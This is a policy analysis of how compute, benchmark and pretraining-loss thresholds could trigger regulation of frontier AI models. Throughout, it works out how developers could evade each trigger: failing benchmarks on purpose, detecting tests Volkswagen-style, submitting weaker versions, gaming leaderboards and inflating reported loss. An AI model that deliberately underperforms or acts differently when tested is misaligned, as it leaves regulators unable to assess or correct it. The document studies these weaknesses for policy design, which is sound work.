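Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to train a teacher model towards its student's total. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which put the direct cost of developing its V3 model at less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model that helped train V3. Erben and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably tell how much of a teacher's training ends up as capability in its student. They would count the operations used to run the teacher while it supplies probabilities to the student, but not those used to train the teacher.

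### Building on someone else's model

A company can also start from an existing model. If another company developed that model, the European Commission normally treats the company modifying it as the provider of a new model only when the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is set high to keep most fine-tuning outside the rules.

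It also leaves a gap when unconnected companies train the same model in turn. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold of 10^25. But the first company stayed below the threshold and the second used less than one-third of the original compute, so on a plain reading neither has to notify the Commission, although a single company that did all the training would have to.

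Pistillo and Villalobos would use 15% instead of a third. They proposed this for a US executive order, since revoked, that did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. They wanted a cut-off that would separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining in disguise, and chose the smallest amount of extra training that would produce a detectable improvement. Taking this to be a 2% fall in loss, they used a scaling law with an exponent of 0.15:

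0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

An improvement of 2% would therefore take 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%. This calculation leaves out the loss floor, which more compute cannot lower. On the curve used earlier, which includes the floor, cutting the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model's total loss by 2% would take about four times as much compute. A single percentage is therefore unlikely to work for both further pretraining, where 15% may be much too low, and reasoning training, where it may be too high, since o1-high probably improved on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute.

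Pistillo and Villalobos also consider model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. Savings reported in studies range from 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. They would lower the EU's threshold for such models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 FLOP to be cautious.

### Computing at the time of use

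A developer can make a model perform better after training by letting it work longer on each request, or by having it try many times and choosing the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, where answers can often be checked, even more compute per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase.

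They would convert this extra computing into training compute and add it to the total. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP used 1,000 times the normal amount per request, a regulator would treat it as if it had been trained with 10^26. The weakness of this proposal is that the total would no longer be fixed once training ended. Users can often choose how long a model works, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Erben and colleagues leave out such computing because it takes place after the developer's work is done. Cost limits the loophole somewhat because the developer or its customers must pay for the extra operations on every request.

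### What the US states count

California's SB 53 also counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a developer can't stay under 10^26 operations by dividing its work into stages. But the law does not mention distillation or synthetic data. A student model trained from scratch is not obviously a modification of its teacher, so a developer in California could reasonably leave the teacher's compute out of its count.

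The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. This is close to the first remedy that Pistillo and Villalobos propose, but it adds a minimum cost to exempt small student models. Lawmakers later amended the act to follow California's more closely, and the Illinois law is also similar to California's.

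### Designing a chip to fit a rule

In one well-documented case, a company designed a product around a hardware limit. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that met or exceeded two limits. The first was a limit of 4,800 on calculating speed, which the department measured by multiplying trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second was a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on data exchange with other chips, which was exactly the A100's speed.

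Nvidia then sold a version called the A800 in China. It calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so it was legal to export. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange limit and restricted chips by calculating performance instead, which covered the A800 and the H800.

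Nvidia gave up some of the performance that the rule measured and kept the part that its customers needed more, without falsifying anything. The loss was partly real, because slower connections make it harder to train on very large clusters. But the chips were still good enough to train a leading model, and the department took a year to respond. AI developers could similarly move work into whatever category a FLOP count leaves out.

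### More capability from the same count

Capability can also rise when nobody is trying to avoid a rule. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from an early score of 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition for American school students. This training took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Tools such as web search and programming environments can improve a model's results further without extra training.

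Epoch AI argues that the usual count misses these gains because it treats all operations as equally useful. If pretraining efficiency were the only thing changing, regulators could lower the threshold from time to time. But developers are also changing how they divide compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning, distillation and other methods, and nobody knows how to predict what each contributes or how they affect one another. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and could soon make up most of the total.

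Erben and colleagues also warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing old base models and improving them with post-training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, because spending on training was still rising quickly. That rise is a reason to expect the most capable models to stay above the threshold, but we can infer little from it about models below the threshold. The Commission can designate those models individually, but only if it notices them.

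A regulator could try to correct the count by giving more weight to the operations that improve a model most. But to set the weights, it would have to test how much each kind of training improves performance, and a developer could influence those tests. An unweighted count avoids this problem because it does not depend on performance. For the same reason, it can miss a powerful model even when the developer reports the count honestly.

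## Are triggers based directly on benchmark scores easier to manipulate?

A regulator could test models and act on the score itself, which would catch efficient models that an operation count misses. Larsen proposes this as a replacement for effective compute. A company would repeat its thorough safety tests after every 5% improvement on a simple benchmark such as MMLU or GPQA, rather than after every doubling of effective compute. Larsen thinks this rule would be clearer, cope better with new kinds of model and cost little to run. A developer can defeat either rule by making its model do badly on the benchmark, but effective compute also depends on a reference curve, which gives people more to dispute.

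### Points or multiples?

Under a fixed threshold, a trigger based on benchmark scores is as easy to evade as one based on effective compute. Each score on a given reference curve corresponds to one effective-compute figure, so a developer whose model is just over the threshold has to make it answer the same number of additional questions incorrectly under either trigger.

A trigger based directly on benchmark scores removes the arguments about the curve. In the earlier example, two reasonable curves gave the same model an effective compute of four times and almost eleven times its physical compute, but its score was 83.3% in both cases. With a direct trigger, nobody has to estimate the training compute of old models, tune an outdated method or extend a curve beyond its last data point.

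When a rule is triggered by growth since the last assessment, the unit used to measure growth also affects how much a developer has to hide. Suppose a new model has six times the effective compute of the last-assessed model, and each tenfold increase in compute quadruples the odds of a correct answer. If the old model scored 50%, the new one should score about 75%. To avoid a new assessment, the developer must keep the score below 70% under a rule triggered by a fourfold increase in effective compute, but below 55% under Larsen's rule, if its threshold is read as five percentage points. If the old model scored 92%, the new one should score 97.1%, and hiding less than one percentage point is enough under either rule. Once a last-assessed model scores above 95%, a five-point rise is impossible, so Larsen's rule can never trigger another assessment.

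One argument for effective compute is that tests need replacing as models improve, and five points on one test are not the same amount of progress as five points on a harder one. Multiples of compute give successive tests a common scale, so a regulator could change the test and keep the rule. But this requires a reference curve for each test, and older models may all score close to zero on a hard new test, leaving no trend to fit a curve to. The same improvement can also convert to very different multiples on different tests, as it did for o1-high on GPQA Diamond and MATH. A simpler way to link two tests is to run a well-known model on the new one and use its score as the new threshold.

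### The benchmark route in EU law

The EU's AI Act already allows regulators to use benchmarks. In the European Commission's text of Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable methods "including indicators and benchmarks". The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. The act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard should rise as the best models improve.

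The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In doing so, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmark results as well as the model's size, training compute and number of users. Neither Article 51 nor the annex names a test or a pass mark. A developer therefore has no published score to stay just below, but it also can't tell in advance whether a good result will bring its model under the rules.

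The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, asked outside experts how to fill this gap. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest six tests. GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 appeared earlier in this report. The others are:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten possible answers to each question
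- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks
- SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes faults in real software (they would use 50 of its 500 tasks)
- MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering (they would use a smaller "lite" version)

They would avoid tests that cost more than about $1,000 to run or take a skilled person more than three days.

To combine the results, they use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which models differ most. When they tried it on 33 models and the first four tests, the weighted sum explained 69% of the variation in scores.

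Their formula writes each benchmark result as a fraction and multiplies it by a weight of 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH Level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. It then adds the four products and subtracts 5.25 to get the model's combined score.

The regulator picks a reference model, and that model's score becomes the threshold. The paper uses GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an example, but says that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice.

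| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 73.9% | 59.6% | 88.0% | 93.9% | 2.53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (threshold) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

Llama 3.1 405B is well below this threshold even though its training compute was almost four times the EU's limit. The same model can therefore trigger regulation by one route but not the other.

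DeepSeek-R1 came third from bottom because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues point this out and describe the table as a proof of concept. Still, the result shows how an ordinary fault in the test setup can unintentionally make a strong reasoning model look harmless.

### How easily could a developer get under the line?

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect a developer that wants a low result to fail whichever test reduces the combined score most, which in their formula is GPQA Diamond. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B could have dropped below GPT-4o's combined score by losing 3.5 percentage points on that test, or about seven of its 198 questions. This would not work for a model far above GPT-4o's combined score, such as o1-mini, which would have to lose about 47 percentage points from its GPQA Diamond score of 59.6%.

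The proposal undoes much of this protection by screening out weak models early to reduce testing. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is not tested further. The rest are tested on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%, and only those that pass go on to the remaining tests and the formula. (The proposal does not make clear whether a model is screened out for missing either of these two cut-offs or only for missing both.) Under this procedure, a developer could keep o1-mini from triggering regulation by lowering its MMLU-Pro score by just nine points. The percentages are only illustrative, but any early exit based on one test lets a developer concentrate on lowering the score on that test.

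To limit manipulation, the proposal requires that the model reason step by step and see no worked examples in the question-and-answer tests, and that the score on three of the four tests be averaged over three runs. Developers may not train on the test questions to raise or lower the score. If the regulator gets a much better result using the method the developer reported, the regulator's result stands. Hobbhahn and colleagues admit that weak elicitation would be harder to prevent on the two tests where the model works with software tools, because the setup leaves more room for choice.

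They also checked how much the ranking of models changed when they added random noise to the scores or left out a test. The ranking changed little, and its rank correlation with the original order stayed above 0.91 when any one test was removed. This is good evidence that the ranking is robust to accidental errors, but weaker evidence that the trigger is hard to manipulate. A developer near the threshold would push one score in one direction, and a model can cross the threshold while the overall ranking hardly changes.

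### When does a modified model count as new?

In a second study for the Joint Research Centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examine when a changed model differs enough from the original to count as a new one. They use two methods to compare the model's behaviour before and after the change.

Their preferred method estimates each model's level of ability in four broad areas and adds up the differences. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* describes these areas, which include attention, comprehension, and quantitative and logical reasoning. If one update raises reasoning by half a level and the next raises comprehension by half a level, the total difference from the original is one level. Small updates in the same direction therefore accumulate, as they did under Anthropic's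 fourfold trigger. A measure that recorded only the largest change in any one area would still show half a level.

The other method compares the two models' answers question by question and corrects for agreement that would happen anyway:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both models answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would give the same answer about 65% of the time. If these two give the same answer to 90% of the questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.71. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

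Pacchiardi and colleagues set no cut-off for either measure because they consider that a policy choice. Under their approach, failing the test on purpose can backfire, because a large fall in ability also counts as a change. To avoid a trigger based on difference, a developer would have to make the new model resemble the old one. Matching four ability levels might be feasible, but matching the answers would also mean reproducing the old model's mistakes. The developer could still cheat by submitting the old model. The measures also indicate only that a model has changed, not that it is dangerous.

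### Has the Commission adopted these proposals?

The Commission does not appear to have adopted either proposal. Both studies carry a notice that they do not represent its position, and the Joint Research Centre (2025) said only that it expected the findings to inform policy. For companies that modify someone else's model, the Commission's guidelines use the one-third share of training compute described in the previous section.

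In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported, citing an internal document, that the Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) adds that a review of the compute threshold remained a priority, and that the lower-priority items might still come that year. The Commission had also not yet requested official technical standards for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), as updated in October 2026.

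The Commission can now check developers' results. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about safety and external evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

### How developers treat public tests

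There is good evidence that companies adapt to a public test when a high score is valuable. In Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site converts the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models.

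"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Chatbot Arena allowed a few companies to test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the rating by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests, so this practice could make a model look clearly better than an equally good rival.

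Singh and colleagues also trained a model on data mixtures with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. When they raised the share from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as evidence that developers can fit their models to the site. Some of the gain may reflect real improvement, because the data contain the kind of requests people make, but a developer with more of these data has an advantage on the leaderboard either way. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared less than a third.

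Another method is to submit a different version of a model from the one released, as Meta did with Llama 4. The version it put on the leaderboard was an experimental one tuned for conversation. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. This is a remark from an interview rather than the finding of an investigation, but LeCun was senior at the company.

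A test can also be vulnerable even if there is no sign that anyone has exploited it. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. *How to game the METR plot* says that the best models of 2025 had horizons of between one and four hours, and that METR's data then contained only 14 tasks of that length. The topics were public, so a company could train on similar tasks and raise its model's score, perhaps without meaning to. The post shows no case of a company doing this. Having so few tasks also makes the score easier to lower. METR reads the horizon off a fitted curve, much as an evaluator reads off effective compute, and failing three of the 14 tasks would remove more than a fifth of the possible successes in the range that mattered most.

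### From raising scores to lowering them

All these cases concern high scores, whereas a trigger gives companies a reason to seek low ones. Some of the same methods can lower scores equally well. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two points, the worst of ten runs will on average be about three points too low, just as the best will be about three points too high. A company can also enter a weak version of its model to stay below a threshold, just as it can enter a specially tuned one to win a contest.

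Training a model to score lower on a benchmark should be technically easier than training it to score higher. A model has to learn something to get more answers right, even if it only memorises them, but any model can give wrong answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that it is much harder to add skills or knowledge to a model than to remove them. The difficulty for a developer trying to evade a trigger is preserving the model's other abilities, and the leaderboard cases provide no evidence of whether this is possible.

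The leaderboard cases show that a company can shape a published result by choosing what to submit and what to disclose, and that the people running the test may allow it. They do not show that companies would cheat a regulator. Meta risked embarrassment over Llama 4, whereas a company that makes a false statement to the Commission can be fined.

Volkswagen is the best-known example of a company whose product behaved differently under an official test. Its diesel cars contained software that detected the emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation in 2015, after university researchers measured exhaust from cars on the road. The software could recognise the test because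 the test procedure was standard. A detailed protocol like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues propose makes careless testing less likely, but it could also make an AI test easier to recognise.

Cheating on a benchmark would be harder to detect than Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The right equipment can measure a car's emissions on any drive, but a model's dangerous abilities may appear only if someone works hard to elicit them. Investigators could also find Volkswagen's instructions in the software, whereas a trained model's parameters contain no readable instructions for when to fail. Volkswagen also had a different motive, because the false results made its cars look cleaner and helped to sell them, while a falsely low benchmark score makes an AI model look worse.

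### Worn-out and leaked questions

Even without deliberate manipulation, a fixed test becomes less useful over time. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the reason in a simple theoretical model:

usefulness of a question = φ(difficulty − ability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is largest when a question's difficulty matches the ability of the best models. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures to what extent developers or their models have already seen the question or prepared for it. A question is of little use if every leading model can answer it, if none can, or if the answer has leaked.

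If all leading models correctly answer the same 150 of a test's 200 questions, only the other 50 can distinguish between them. A rise of five percentage points then requires ten more correct answers, a fifth of those 50. Esposito and Zhang argue that replacing these questions becomes more expensive as models improve, because fewer experts can write harder ones. That seems plausible, though their data on what experts earn come from micro1, a company that supplies such experts.

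Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updating the tests and thresholds every six months, and retiring a test once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. That could be too late for a rule like Larsen's, because a test on which the best models score 97% would remain in use even though no model could gain another five points on it. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' trial, OpenAI's o3-mini already scored 95% on MATH Level 5 and 97% on HumanEval.

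Leaked test questions usually inflate scores. Under a fixed threshold, this brings some models under the rules unnecessarily, which burdens developers but doesn't help anyone evade them. Under a growth trigger, the effect depends on which model was trained on the questions. Suppose the last-assessed model scored 66% but would have scored 60% if its training data hadn't included some of the answers. If the developer then removes the test questions from its data and trains a model that scores 68%, the measured gain is two points instead of eight, and a five-point trigger doesn't apply. The developer would have done nothing wrong, because removing test questions from training data is good practice.

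### Advertising a high score, reporting a low one

Hobbhahn and colleagues rely partly on reputation to keep developers honest, since customers look at the same scores. This deters manipulation when the regulator and customers see the same result for the same model. A company that advertises 90% on GPQA Diamond but reports 60% to the Commission will have to explain the difference.

The deterrent is weaker for a model just above the threshold. In the example, seven fewer correct answers on GPQA Diamond would have put Qwen2.5-72B below the threshold, and a company that competes mainly on price might accept that in exchange for lighter regulation. The company could also advertise only its results on other tests. Customers care most about new, difficult benchmarks, while a regulator may keep using an older one for continuity. Once companies stop advertising their results on the official test,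 a low score on it does them little commercial harm.

Keeping the regulator's test questions secret involves a similar trade-off. Developers can't train on secret questions, but customers never see the scores, so concern for their reputation no longer discourages developers from failing on purpose. Publishing the questions lets outsiders repeat the test on the model that the company sells, but also makes it easier for developers to train on them.

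## Would a limit on pretraining loss be harder to manipulate?

A regulator could avoid many of the problems with test questions by measuring how well a model predicts text. An evaluator runs the model, as it stands after pretraining, on "held-out" data, which the developer kept out of training. The loss depends on the probability the model gives to each token that comes next. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a prompt or decide how long the model may reason, and the model can't refuse to answer, because it only assigns probabilities to existing text. Chance also affects the result less, because a held-out set can contain millions of tokens, whereas GPQA Diamond has 198 questions.

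Loss also changes smoothly with scale, at least when the developer trains competently. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed supply of text. With standard settings, making the model larger or repeating the text eventually stopped helping. Once they tuned the training properly, loss fell along a simple power law as the model grew.

Loss reflects better training methods, unlike a count of operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed using less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If that figure covers all the training California counts, those models are below the state's threshold however capable they are.

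Developers already try to lower loss, because a model that predicts better is usually a better starting point for post-training. A developer that actually made its model worse at prediction would probably lose capability, as Cedar did. Heim and Koessler therefore expected loss to be harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, is more sceptical. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. How hard a loss limit would be to manipulate depends largely on whether a developer can raise the reported loss without making the model worse.

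Outsiders would also find it difficult to check a model's pretraining loss. Companies usually sell only the post-trained model, so customers can run test questions on that version but can't measure the pretraining loss without the company's cooperation.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Kaplan was replying to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. Companies normally keep their models' losses secret, but Pachocki disclosed those of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and linked them to abilities that appeared as those models developed.

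| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Major mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but expected to be transformative |

These losses are far below the floor of 1.9 in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling law because OpenAI measures them on different data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, and code is usually more predictable than prose.

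Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out. A loss limit would forbid models whose loss is too low, so a developer trying to evade it would want its model's loss to look high.

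The proposal is still an outline. As PYMNTS notes, Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, and the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of loss as a shared measure:

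1. Companies use different test data and training data, so their losses are hard to compare.
2. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about.
3. It misses progress outside pretraining, especially in step-by-step reasoning.
4. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless called perplexity "a natural metric to track" and to set limits around. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces her comment on his blog, also considers it a good candidate to be one of several measures, but thinks it leaves out at least half of what matters. He questions how much of the leap in mathematics came from lower loss, because the models were also improving in other ways.

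### Comparing losses between companies

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, soon reported that the company's MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to that of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was possible because OpenAI let Microsoft use the test set and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Suleyman acknowledged that this access was a special case.

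Companies that use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, can't compare losses directly. Predicting one long token is generally harder than predicting one short token, but the long token also covers more text. Suleyman suggested that companies might report bits per byte instead, which measures the error per unit of text:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

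Dividing by ln 2, or about 0.693, converts the loss from natural logarithms into bits. Suppose two models both have a loss of 0.80 per token, but one uses tokens that average 4 bytes and the other uses tokens that average 4.5. The first model's loss is 0.80 / (0.693 × 4) ≈ 0.289 bits per byte and the second's is 0.80 / (0.693 × 4.5) ≈ 0.256. The second model predicts the text better, with a loss per byte about 11% lower, but a rule based on loss per token would treat the two as equal.

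A developer could use the same arithmetic to evade such a rule. If its model has a loss of 0.80 per token with 4-byte tokens, it could switch to 4.5-byte tokens. A new model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss of 0.90 per token. Measuring loss in bits per byte prevents this.

A change of tokeniser may also have distorted OpenAI's own graph. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph does not correct for the tokeniser introduced with GPT-4o. If its tokens are longer, later models would look worse than they should beside GPT-4, and the graph would hide some progress. Mowshowitz also reports a broader worry from the philosopher Toby Ord that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, partly because OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data.

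Bits per byte can't correct for differences in the data. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that any large held-out set mixes many kinds of language, and that a model that predicts one kind well may not predict the others well. OpenAI's models may have an advantage on OpenAI's code if they trained on similar code from the company. A common test set would have to come from somewhere else, and someone would have to keep it out of every company's training data.

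Anthropic has also published a loss curve, but it uses its own data and units. Faisal explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are therefore comparable. Mowshowitz considers that acceptable at first, because changes in loss within one family of models matter most. Those changes would be enough for a rule that triggers an assessment when a company's loss falls by a set amount, but a common limit requires losses that are comparable across companies.

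### How far away is the floor?

Even on a single test set, nobody knows how much progress a given fall in loss represents. A programmer's choice of a name or a number is partly arbitrary, so no model can predict code perfectly. The floor in the scaling law, L₀, allows for this. When loss falls from L₁ to L₂, effective compute grows by:

((L₁ − L₀) / (L₂ − L₀))^(1/b)

For illustration, assume that the exponent b is 0.1. The table shows how the growth depends on the floor.

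| Assumed floor | Growth from 0.91 to 0.76 | Growth from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33 times | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 95 times | 23 times |
| 0.6 | 750 times | 315 times |

The exponent is also a guess, and 0.1 may be too high. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord writes that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as earlier models. Its loss was about 0.876, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4. With a floor of 0.6, that improvement would fit an exponent of about 0.05. Halving the exponent squares every figure in the table, so 750 becomes about 560,000.

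A regulator therefore could not space its limits evenly. With an exponent of 0.1 and a floor of 0.6, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.73 would multiply the effective compute needed by 8, the next reduction of 0.03 would multiply it by 14, and the one after that by 35. Pachocki similarly warns that, near the floor, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

Small misstatements also matter more when the loss is close to the floor. A developer whose true loss is 0.76 would have to report about 0.80 to hide a fourfold increase in effective compute if the floor is 0.5, but only 0.784 if the floor is 0.6. Making tokens 5% longer would by itself raise the loss per token to almost 0.80.

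Researchers can estimate a floor by extending a fitted curve, as Kim and colleagues did. But their estimate is the lowest loss that one training method could reach with a limited supply of text. A better method might reach a lower loss, so this kind of estimate doesn't show how unpredictable the data are.

### Raising the loss without weakening the model

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that developers could change training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, and so evade a limit while giving up almost nothing. How much they would give up with a frontier model is uncertain, but several methods are plausible.

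The simplest way to manipulate a pretraining loss measurement is to change the pretraining data. If the official test consists of code, a developer could remove much of the code from that data and teach the model to program later. The pretrained model would predict the test poorly even if the finished model programmed well. Data selection can change what a model is good at. *Perplexed by Perplexity* (2024) describes using a small model to score pretraining text by its perplexity and keeping only text within a chosen range. A much larger model trained on that selection performed significantly better on downstream tasks.

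A developer that chooses its own held-out data can more easily avoid the limit by picking text full of random identifiers and arbitrary names. No model can predict these reliably, so the loss can't fall far however good the model becomes. If the limit were a loss of 0.70 on such data, it might never apply to anyone.

The rule would also have to define where pretraining ends. Pachocki acknowledges that new methods can blur the distinction between stages of training. A developer could measure the loss early, then continue training on ordinary text and call it post-training.

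Making a model overconfident can raise its loss as well, because loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the right answer as well as on whether it ranks that answer first. Suppose a test has two possible answers to each question. A cautious model always gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% and is right 75% of the time. A bolder model gives its preferred answer 95% and is right 80% of the time. Their losses are:

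cautious: −0.75 ln 0.70 − 0.25 ln 0.30 ≈ 0.57

bold: −0.80 ln 0.95 − 0.20 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.64

The bold model is more accurate but has the higher loss, because each confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. It would have to be right about 82% of the time to match the cautious model's loss. A developer could therefore raise a well-calibrated model's loss by exaggerating its probabilities, without changing its first choice at any step. An evaluator with access to the model could undo this particular trick by rescaling the probabilities to find the lowest loss.

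This kind of trade-off comes from Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, who work at Google DeepMind. They also proved that a model can make a mistake that barely affects its loss. Their proof concerns a transformer that has to copy a string of zeros and ones, always choosing the likelier digit. It goes as follows:

1. Assume that the model confidently and correctly copies every opening stretch of some endless string.
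2. Take a long stretch of that string and flip one digit.
3. In the class of transformers they study, which includes most current designs, changing one digit among very many has almost no effect on the output. The model therefore reproduces the original string and gets the flipped digit wrong.
4. Loss is an average over all N digits, and the proof assumes a limit on how much one wrong prediction can cost. The mistake therefore adds an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

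If the model is completely certain of the original string, its loss on the altered strings approaches zero as they get longer, even though it copies every one of them incorrectly. The proof shows that such strings exist, but not that they are common, so it doesn't show that loss will rank two frontier models incorrectly on a large, varied test.

Veličković and colleagues also tested when the ranking fails. They trained a small transformer to determine whether a string of up to 16 digits contained an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, copies with lower loss tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. On strings of 128 digits, copies with higher loss tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses.

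The result suggests that loss is a good guide to a model's accuracy only on data like its training data, although the model was tiny and strings eight times longer than any in training are an extreme test. A regulator that chose unfamiliar data to prevent developers from preparing for the test might therefore get a less informative measurement.

### Progress after pretraining

Even without these tricks, a developer under a loss limit can make its models much more capable by improving post-training. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI developed its reasoning models during that time. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

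Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
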